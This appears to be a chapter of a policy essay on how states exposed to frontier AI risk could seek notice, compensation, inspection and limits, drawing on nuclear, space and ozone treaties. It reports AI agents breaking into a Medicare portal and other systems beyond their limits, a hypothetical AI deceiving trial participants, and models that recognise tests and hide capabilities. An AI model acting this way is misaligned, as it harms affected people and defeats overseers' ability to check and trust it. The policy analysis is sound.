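- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later.
- 15 September: the agency confirmed the weakness, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline.
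- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's breach of a Medicare web portal 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after the company learned of it. Later that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while in New York. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

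On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice of any future breach and supported mandatory reporting. The Australian government is considering such a rule and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is examining whether the breach violated Australian law, but does not appear to have asked OpenAI for compensation.

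Attribution took climate researchers decades, but it was complete in the Australian case. OpenAI had built the agent, chosen its task and run it, so no supplier or customer could share the blame. But Australia knew this only because OpenAI told it. Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The other known cases may also make attribution look easier than it is. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as companies whose agents got into outsiders' systems in 2026. In Google's case, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May (bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026)). A company that hid such incidents would look safer than any of these.

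Inspection is also easier, because an inspector would have to visit a few companies instead of millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes. But OpenAI said the week before the hearing that its own search for past misbehaviour covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate a year's search would cost over $180 million, which few regulators in exposed states could afford. The rest would need the company to do the search and independent experts to check it.

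The case is weak as a legal claim. The breach probably did too little damage to count as significant harm, and it happened before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so the United States could say it had not foreseen anything similar. The delay is harder to excuse, because by August the American government knew that agents under test could break into outside systems, and a rule making companies warn foreign victims promptly would have been an obvious part of due diligence.

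Australia also had advantages that most exposed states lack. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. A country with a smaller market might just get another email to a public inbox. Every government should give AI companies a contact point that is staffed around the clock, which costs very little, and press for a rule requiring companies to use it.

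### State secrets and a private line

Frontier AI can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so a developer state may treat test results as military secrets and refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Governments have little reason to be this secretive about a cement plant. A developer state may also intervene for its own reasons. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. This supports a claimant's argument that the American government has real control over frontier AI. It also means that, in a sense, the off switch Barbados wants already exists under Washington's control.

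When the source is concentrated, a few powerful states could also make a deal among themselves. No two governments could settle climate change alone, but the United States and China have most of the leading AI developers. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China still called it AI in its statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

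Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the US-China AI incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If a breach like the one in Australia happened in China, it would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

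Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Exposed states should support this even though they are outside the talks, because a government cannot warn anyone about an incident its companies have concealed from it.

The US-China dialogue on AI has made modest progress. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two countries expected to share good practice for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found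 no major breakthrough and a worsening dispute over chips. Before the first summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

Nothing announced so far gives other countries a right to a warning. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital in Ghana, this arrangement would not require the United States to warn Ghana. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasts the arrangement with a declaration that leaders of 20 countries and the European Union signed in September. The United States and China did not sign it. The signatories want governments to report serious incidents to one another and the UN to consider a body that could check compliance.

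The two powers have a good reply, because a misunderstood cyberattack between them could lead to a war that harms everyone. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, says other countries have a strong interest in the two being able to cooperate. Exposed states have more to gain by extending the channel than by opposing it. They could ask for a rule that when either side reports an incident affecting a third country, it must also tell that country.

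### Open weights and many deployers

The source of AI risk becomes less concentrated once a developer publishes a model's weights, because thousands of companies and individuals can then run the model, remove its safeguards or build it into other products. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, out of reach of rules that cover only Western developers. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) estimates that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. The drop shows how quickly customers can switch to cheaper suppliers, although it does not measure revenue or total use.

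If someone in Brazil uses a modified Chinese model to attack a bank in Kenya, the claim begins to resemble a climate case, with a long chain of contributors who can all blame one another. Tran observes that the original developer's liability in such a case is legally unsettled.

But publishing the weights was a single decision by one company, and its government could have demanded tests beforehand. That decision is a weakest link, because one company that publishes a dangerous model can undo the restrictions that all its rivals place on theirs. Companies also usually keep control of their newest and most capable systems. A claimant can therefore treat the source as concentrated until publication and more diffuse afterwards. The later remedies are much weaker after publication, which is another reason to put most effort into prior safeguards. The objection is strongest for older models whose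 weights are already public, since their developers cannot recall them, whatever duties they are given.

### Reactor owners who insure one another

Nuclear power has the same combination of few operators and potentially enormous damage. When private insurers would not offer American power companies enough cover in the 1950s, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which put up to $500 million of public money behind $60 million of private insurance. The companies later replaced the public layer. Today the scheme works as follows:

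1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. The two layers together come to roughly $16 billion.
3. If even that is not enough, Congress decides what to do.

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly gave cash to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, so the bill never reached the layer of coverage shared by the reactor owners.

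That shared layer is the part most worth copying for AI, because it gives every company a financial reason to worry about the most careless one. If ten frontier developers each promised $1.5 billion, they would have $15 billion for a disaster that any of them caused, without setting the money aside beforehand. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners also set up an institute that sends experts to inspect each member's plants. AI companies compete far more directly than power companies in different regions, so they would be less willing to let rivals inspect them, and an independent inspector would have to do it instead.

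The main treaties on nuclear accidents that cross borders are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both hold the operator liable regardless of fault, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and require it to carry insurance. In return, they allow a limit on what it has to pay. Victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. Similar rules for AI would give a bank in Barbados one clear defendant, but the bank would probably have to sue in California. The single-defendant rule fits a developer testing its own agent very well but fits an open-weight model badly, because the model may have thousands of operators.

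No major accident has tested these treaties, but Japan's experience after Fukushima in 2011 suggests that the sums they provide for would be too small. Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability and required ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and a state-backed body had to advance most of the money to the operator. Unlimited liability does little for victims if the company cannot pay and no government helps cover the claims.

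### Chernobyl, where nobody claimed

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union, although the source was soon clear and scientists could measure the contamination in each country.

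At the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union had not joined either nuclear liability treaty and did not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a claimant had no obvious court. Several governments that could have complained also had reactors and had reason to fear the precedent. Foreign governments compensated their own farmers and herders instead. Britain restricted the movement of sheep from some Welsh and Cumbrian farms until 2012. Dozens of donors, many of them countries that the fallout had reached, later spent about €2 billion on making the ruined reactor safe, mainly on a steel arch to cover it.

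Chernobyl shows that good attribution isn't enough. The disaster had one source, one responsible state and measurable damage, yet the victims still bore the losses. An exposed state also needs a defendant that has already accepted a duty to pay and a place to bring the claim. It shouldn't rely too much on rich allies that hope to build frontier AI themselves, since they may hesitate as the nuclear states did.

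Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a treaty that requires a state to report a nuclear accident at once if it could have significant radiological effects in another country. The Soviet Union joined it. The AI incidents of 2026 may offer a similar opportunity to agree on warnings, and negotiators can use the long silence about the Medicare portal as a simple example of what a notification treaty should prevent.

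### Canada's bill for a satellite

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 comes closest to the rule an exposed state would want. If a space object does damage on the ground, the state that launched it must pay, whether or not anyone was careless. A state that hosts the launch is liable even if a private company built and launched the rocket. The victim's government can claim compensation through diplomatic channels without first going to the other country's courts.

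Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet reconnaissance satellite, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978. Radioactive debris fell across hundreds of kilometres but injured nobody. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. That covered about a fifth of the total cost, and Canadian taxpayers paid the rest.

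Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia could have sent a claim for the Medicare breach directly to the US government, without proving that OpenAI or any American official had been careless. The United States could then have recovered the money from OpenAI. The space convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and Canada had to argue that clean-up costs counted too. But Australia's losses were mostly staff time, investigations and a portal it had to switch off. An AI treaty should name these costs, because otherwise it would provide little compensation for the most common kind of incident.

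The space treaty also has a weak procedure for settling disputes. If talks fail, either side can have a commission set up to decide the claim, but the decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Even with the United States as a close ally, Canada settled for half of its claim. Negotiators for an exposed state should insist on a binding decision.

### The Montreal Protocol

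In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made them, and the American company DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world market. Governments could therefore regulate the factories instead of everyone who owned a refrigerator. They later agreed to end production almost completely, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

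The treaty used three tools besides the cuts:

- Grace period: developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply.
- Fund: from 1990 industrial countries agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They have contributed more than $4 billion, in shares based on the UN's budget scale rather than on whatever each chose to give.
- Trade measures: members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them.

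China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after governments had agreed on its fund, so their refusal to join gave them bargaining power. Unlike the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, the Montreal fund had assigned contributions, and its donors badly wanted China and India to participate in return. Exposed states without an AI industry cannot make a comparable threat, but a country about to build frontier AI can, and it could bargain for help with safety testing.

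Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade measures. Anomaly explains that these took effect once enough countries had signed, which made staying out expensive and let members trust that others would join. The Kyoto Protocol bound only 38 wealthy countries, and it neither pressed others to join nor assured members that they would. An AI agreement that bound only American companies would have the same defect. Exposed states could add some pressure by refusing to buy models from developers that reject inspection. According to the Tribune, competition between Washington and Beijing for customers gives countries such as India real leverage. A small island would get most of its leverage from buying jointly with other countries.

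The ten-year grace period for CFCs should not carry over to AI. A few latecomers could keep using CFCs for that long without ruining the result, because protecting the ozone layer depends on combined effort. But a single frontier developer that skipped safety tests for ten years could cause the disaster everyone else was trying to prevent.

AI also lacks two things that made the Montreal Protocol work. Anomaly notes that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, which is why the treaty cost so much less than cutting carbon dioxide. A company told to hold back its strongest model has no equally profitable substitute to sell. The Protocol also worked because outsiders can detect banned CFC emissions by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of it to eastern China.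 Australia, by contrast, could not detect an AI agent inside its own portal. Any AI treaty modelled on Montreal would have to give inspectors access to developers' records, because monitoring stations abroad could not detect violations.

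## When the harm would be human extinction

Treaties on reactors and satellites provide for compensation after an accident, which requires survivors to claim it and to pay it. Human extinction would leave no one to do either, so an exposed state that fears it needs remedies that work beforehand. It also has to explain why it has a grievance at all, since the developer state's own people would die too.

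### Nobody left to pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court ordered. Any company is judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example in Noema of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to prevent more deaths. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Liability therefore deters developers least from causing these disasters.

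*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise not to help disaster victims. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that extinction would make governments judgment-proof too, meaning they could not pay for the harm.

Developers' fear of their own deaths may not replace the fear of lawsuits as a deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why, using a model of a race between developers. In simplified form, suppose a developer expects to gain $100 billion by releasing a system first, and puts its own expected loss from a catastrophe at $500 billion. If it goes first, it expects to end up $400 billion worse off. If it holds back and a rival releases an equally dangerous system, it expects to lose the full $500 billion. The expected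 loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so the developer goes first however bad the catastrophe would be.

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the rival would go ahead anyway. If both could stop, each would compare a $400 billion loss with no loss, and the size would matter. Fear of extinction is therefore a much better reason for agreeing on limits than for acting alone.

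### Three harms to one island

A hypothetical island state with 200,000 people and an annual output of $2 billion could suffer three very different kinds of harm from AI.

| Harm | Loss | What money could do afterwards | What would help beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent shuts down power and electronic payments for several days | $50 million | Cover nearly all of the loss | Backup systems and prompt warnings |
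| An AI-assisted attack wrecks the banks and the port, and output falls by 40% for three years | $2.4 billion | Pay for rebuilding, but not bring back people who died or emigrated | Inspection of developers and emergency credit agreed in advance |
| AI causes human extinction | Every life | Nothing | Inspection, consent and limits on development |

A fund could easily pay for the outage. The economic collapse would cost almost two years of income from the 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic, and if the same attack hit 20 similar countries at once, the total would be $48 billion. The island would need a loan within days and compensation later, but it would still have good reason to ask for safeguards now, and safeguards are the only thing it can ask for when the harm would be human extinction.

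A government should keep these demands separate. If it asks for one fund to cover all three, a developer state can offer money for power cuts and claim to have addressed the complaint about extinction.

### What survives a drowned country

The closest climate comparison is a low-lying island state that loses its territory to the sea. Its people may lose their homes, their ancestors' graves and a way of life that depends on a particular reef. No payment can replace these things, though much else survives.

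Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, changed its constitution in 2023 to declare that the state will exist permanently, whatever happens to its land. Australia recognised this in a treaty the same year and agreed to let up to 280 Tuvaluans settle there each year. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the elements that originally made it a state. Tuvalu could therefore keep its UN vote, its income from fishing licences and its right to bring claims. Its people could keep their language and songs in Brisbane, though perhaps for only a few generations.

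McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, observes that people use "existential" both for threats to one community and for threats to the whole species. He accepts the complaint that a focus on the species can overlook Indigenous peoples who have already suffered cultural devastation and the loss of their lands. An exposed state can fairly call either threat existential, but it should say which one it means, because people displaced by rising seas survive and still need land, visas and money.

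McLaughlin also explains why philosophers of climate justice have written so little about extinction. They start from a limit on warming strict enough to prevent much smaller harms. Darrel Moellendorf, for example, says that warming must not set back the fight against global poverty. Such a limit already rules out extinction, so the duties to cut emissions never had to depend on that risk. AI has no such agreed limit, and a claimant cannot simply take one from climate ethics.

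### Unequal gain and no say

Since extinction would spare nobody, any unfairness between countries has to arise before it happens. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting by asking who faces a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. The same person can be in all three groups. People in a developer state face the risk, receive most of the benefits and can at least vote for the government that regulates the AI companies. People in an exposed state face the same risk but gain less and cannot vote for that government.

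Even when every country faces the same danger, a developer state may not count all the harm it might cause. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 4%. If its government considers only them, it ignores 96% of the people who would die. Even if the United States and China each counted their own people, nearly four-fifths of the world's population would be left out.

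The prospect of 340 million deaths gives a developer state reason enough for caution. But in the race model, a government can value its citizens' lives and still press ahead because it expects its rival to do so. An exposed state isn't in the race, so it has nothing to win that would offset the danger.

### When is it acceptable to endanger other people?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, compares AI developers to a taxi driver. The driver asks a family whether he should jump a bridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas AI companies have asked hardly any of the people whose lives are at stake.

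The most direct view is that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent. AI development clearly fails this test today. But requiring every person's consent would stop almost everything. Governments could never build an airport if each person could veto it, and anyone without a veto would not have consented in the way a patient consents to surgery. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. People in Barbados cannot vote in American elections, so exposed states would need an international version.

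Another view is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. This allows airports, but it ignores who gets the benefits and who faces the harm, so it could justify endangering people in Malawi to make Californians richer. Even a tiny extinction risk can count heavily against developers under this view. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a lot for one product. He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd advice. That doubt is much less relevant to a risk as large as 1%.

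Hansson offers a better rule in a chapter of *The Ethics of Risk* on fair exchanges of risk. Everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, but a fair system of risk-taking can override that right when it benefits the person exposed. This answers the objection that a right against risk would ban ordinary life. *Risk Ethics* gives the example of driving, which most people would condemn if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were one in ten but accept if it were one in a billion. Drivers also endanger one another, and nearly everyone gains from roads, including pedestrians who need an ambulance.

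Frontier AI is currently an unfair exchange, because exposed states don't build AI that puts Americans in comparable danger, and they get less of the benefit. Developer states could make the exchange fairer by sharing the technology and giving other countries a say in decisions about it. But sharing the benefits can't justify every risk. If a taxi driver offered a family half his fare to cross a dangerous bridge with him, they would still be right to refuse. An exposed state should therefore ask for both a fair exchange and a limit on the risk.

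People disagree about the maximum acceptable risk. The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases. Aaronson's right to accept a 2% risk for himself also doesn't entitle a company to accept it for everyone else.

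### How likely do experts think it is?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from almost zero to near certainty. The largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The means were higher, roughly 14 to 19%, because some researchers gave very high figures.

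A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates than the survey. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 0.38%. These figures are not directly comparable with the survey's, because the tournament did not count outcomes in which humans lost power but survived.

Individual experts disagree even more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at 10 to 20% within thirty years. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has called it less likely than extinction by an asteroid. None of these estimates accounts for the incidents of 2026.

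Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, since nobody has past extinctions or an accepted model to check them against. They are right that the figures are not measurements. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, similarly argues that even when an expert gives an exact probability, everyone else still faces the possibility that the expert is wrong, but he treats this as a reason for caution. Someone who has checked a revolver may say she knows it is empty, yet still refuse to let anyone point it at her head and pull the trigger.

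Governments have risked human extinction before. Physicists preparing the first nuclear test in 1945 considered whether it could ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, and they were right, but a report on the question still called for further work. The American government went ahead without consulting the rest of the world.

An exposed state can say that many serious experts consider the risk of human extinction far higher than the risk of a fatal crash anyone would accept from an airline, and ask developers to show that those experts are wrong. It does not need to decide whether the extinction risk is 0.38% or 20% to make this argument.

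### What a 1% risk would cost

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and count each life as $1 million:

- Value of all lives: 8.2 billion × $1 million = $8,200 trillion
- Expected loss: 1% of $8,200 trillion = $82 trillion

That is about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. The 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 60,000 years to raise it. The figure is proportional to the probability.

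| Chance of extinction | Expected loss at $1 million a life |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $8.2 billion |
| 0.38% | $31 trillion |
| 1% | $82 trillion |
| 5% | $410 trillion |

Even a modest price per life and a sceptical forecast can therefore justify enormous spending on prevention. For the invented island, the expected loss at 1% is $2 billion, equal to its annual output. Using the same price for every life also avoids the usual distortion of giving rich people's lives more weight. American regulators use around $13 million per life, which would raise the total above $1,000 trillion.

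But nobody could collect $82 trillion as a debt. The figure doesn't subtract the lives that AI might save, and the 1% is an assumption. It leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born, who would number in the trillions by some philosophers' count. It also omits Johann Frick's idea, which McLaughlin discusses, that humanity is valuable in itself, so each generation has a reason to keep it going. On that view, extinction is worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths. The sum would be the same if everyone had agreed to the risk, so it doesn't reflect the complaint about consent.

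### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants courts to charge developers for extinction risk before an extinction happens, because no one would be left to collect damages afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that signals a much larger danger, he would have courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people, some of whom fall ill and sue. This shows that the system will pursue a goal by unacceptable means, and the public was lucky to learn it from a drug trial. The developer would pay for the injuries and for the risk of extinction it created by training and releasing the system.

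Each plaintiff's punitive award would be S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A):

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the larger danger, and E_A is the average for all compensable injuries.

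In Weil's example, the chance of extinction is one in a million. At $1 million a life, the expected harm, N, is $8.2 billion. If the patients' injuries come to $2 million out of an expected $20 million, and the precautions that would have protected them are of average usefulness against extinction, their punitive award is one-tenth of N, or $820 million. If those precautions are half as useful as average, the award is $410 million.

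A developer would not reduce its punitive damages just by preventing small injuries, unless it prevented all of them. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this exception is a problem, because companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. His answer is to give great weight to the link between the warning signs and the catastrophe, which the last part of the formula is meant to do. He also told the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly when a disaster is likely to come without smaller harms first. This limitation is serious because a system that could defeat human control might behave well until it was ready to act.

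Trout raises four more objections. This use of punitive damages would be new and might violate the American constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts may struggle to find smaller harms that reliably indicate a risk of extinction, and their estimates of that risk would vary widely. Developers might also see lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies to part of this by proposing that independent testers estimate the danger, using only what the developer could have known when it released the system.

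The scheme is also limited by what a company can pay. At $1 million a life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most about a one-in-8,200 chance of extinction. If the chance were 1%, the punitive damages would be more than the company is worth, and so uncollectable. International courts also do not award punitive damages to states. To seek them, a bank in Barbados would have to sue in an American court that had adopted Weil's rule.

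In a February talk listed by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined punitive damages with liability regardless of fault and insurance requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. Exposed states should support the idea as an addition to safety rules. A case like the Medicare breach is a good candidate for punitive damages because it did little harm but revealed an agent acting outside its limits.

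### Charging for the risk itself

Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong. His scheme would work as follows:

1. A government requires every developer to join if it trains models above a certain level of computing power.
2. It regularly asks independent experts and the developers how likely various disasters are. A scoring method pays people more for answers that prove more common than respondents expected, which gives them a reason to be honest.
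3. It uses the answers to set a fee for each training run, so a riskier run costs more.
4. It spends the money on safety research, adding more public funds to projects that attract support from many developers.

Charging AI developers according to the risk they create is much better than charging by size alone. The American government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity according to their maximum power, which gave owners no reason to run them more carefully. Developers would have an interest in understating the danger, so Trout suggests that the government ignore a company's own answers about risk when calculating that company's fee.

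The fee is still hard to set. At $1 million a life, the fee for a training run would be $8.2 million if the run had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, and $82 trillion if the chance were 1%. An accurate fee for a dangerous system would therefore amount to a ban, while a fee that developers could afford may be too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that governments have struggled to charge risk-based prices even for floods, which happen often. Faivre and Cen (2026) add in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI taxes can miss their target when activity moves elsewhere and may hold back innovation.

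Financial markets could provide another estimate of the danger. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the return they demand indicates how likely they think the disaster is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that some researchers want such bonds to help price the most extreme AI risks, but says that the bonds cannot replace safety standards and audits. The bonds could help price the risk of a banking collapse, but they would reveal very little about the risk of extinction, because investors would not be alive to suffer the loss and so would have no reason to demand a higher return for it.

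A risk charge would also send all the money to the developer state's government and researchers, although 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States. Exposed states should ask for a share to pay for their own evaluators and emergency systems.

### Notice, consent and the veto

Existing law on hazardous activities gives states a basis for requesting notice and consultation, but it does not require their consent. If the harm would be extinction, a right to refuse would address the complaint better than any payment.

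A veto for every state would probably stop frontier development altogether. If each of 193 countries independently had a 1% chance of refusing, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would refuse. Some would refuse because they feared extinction, others to extract money or to help an ally. Poor countries would then lose medicines, crop research and better public services that they had wanted, because of another government's veto, over which their people had no more say than they had over the risk.

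A fairer rule would require two-thirds of all states, including a majority of exposed states, to vote in favor before anyone trains a system above an agreed level of danger. Existing models would stay available, so a clinic could keep using them during the debate. Outvoted countries would still face the danger, so the vote would not amount to consent in the medical sense. The rule would also invite bribery, since a state that badly needs electricity might sell its vote for a power station. The United States and China are very unlikely to accept such a rule soon. Until they do, exposed states can demand notice, a public explanation of the risk and time to respond.

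### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company, with access to its systems, records and staff. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants. An evaluator can notice that a team has skipped a test or disabled a safeguard, which an annual visitor might miss.

Häggström thinks the tests have a fundamental weakness. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet after release, and a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers would then have to know the model was honest before they could trust a result showing it was safe. An evaluator could therefore give the world false confidence that a model is safe.

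This is a good reason not to treat an evaluator's approval as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to keep evaluators out, because they can also check the company's conduct, such as how well it protects its systems and how quickly it reports incidents. Exposed states should press for evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays, and who have the right to warn foreign governments directly. Someone also needs the power to stop a training run when an evaluator finds a serious danger, because otherwise the evaluator may only be able to report it.

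### Limits and bans

Of these measures, only a limit on the most dangerous development could remove the risk entirely. It also addresses the problem in the race model, because each developer can stop without falling behind if it knows that its rivals will stop too. Governments could prohibit systems above a certain capability until developers meet an agreed standard of proof.

A limit could also lead to deaths. If it blocked a system that would have found a malaria vaccine five years sooner, many of the people who died in the meantime would be African children. Aaronson's argument about other threats to humanity has the same logic. Exposed states cannot dismiss this objection, since they say they want AI's benefits. But governments could still permit narrow systems for medical research that lack the abilities that make general systems dangerous. They could also lift the limit later, whereas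 extinction is permanent.

Secret violations are harder to deal with. A country that cheated could gain an advantage over those that complied, so a limit depends on inspection. A state that proposes a limit without a way to check compliance is asking rivals to trust each other when they have strong reasons not to.

### The Marshall Islands against the nuclear powers

The Marshall Islands, a small state where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, has already asked a court to act against a danger to the whole world. On 24 April 2014, it filed applications at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states. Its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, represented it in court.

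In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands asked the International Court of Justice to declare that the United Kingdom had broken its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. It also asked the court to order the United Kingdom to comply within a year, but did not ask for money.

Only three of the nine cases went forward. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains that Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not, and did not consent to the cases against them.

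In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands applied. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute requires that the other state knew, or could not have failed to know, that the claimant opposed its position. In 2013 the Marshall Islands had urged all nuclear states to do more, but had not accused Britain of breaking the law. At a conference in Mexico in 2014 it said that nuclear states were failing in their legal duties, but Britain was not there and the statement did not mention Britain's conduct.

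The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven. Vice-President Yusuf objected that the majority had invented the awareness test and that earlier judgments did not support it. His criticism is persuasive, since Britain could hardly have been surprised that the Marshall Islands opposed its nuclear policy. But a claimant has to plan for the test the majority applied.

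A general speech about AI at the UN would probably fail that test too. An exposed state should write to each developer state separately, name the legal duty and the conduct that breaches it, and ask for an answer by a set date. The Court has said that a state's silence can help establish a dispute when a claim calls for a response. The letter should also say that the state objects to the risk of extinction itself, so that nobody can later argue that it complained only about a harm such as a hacked bank.

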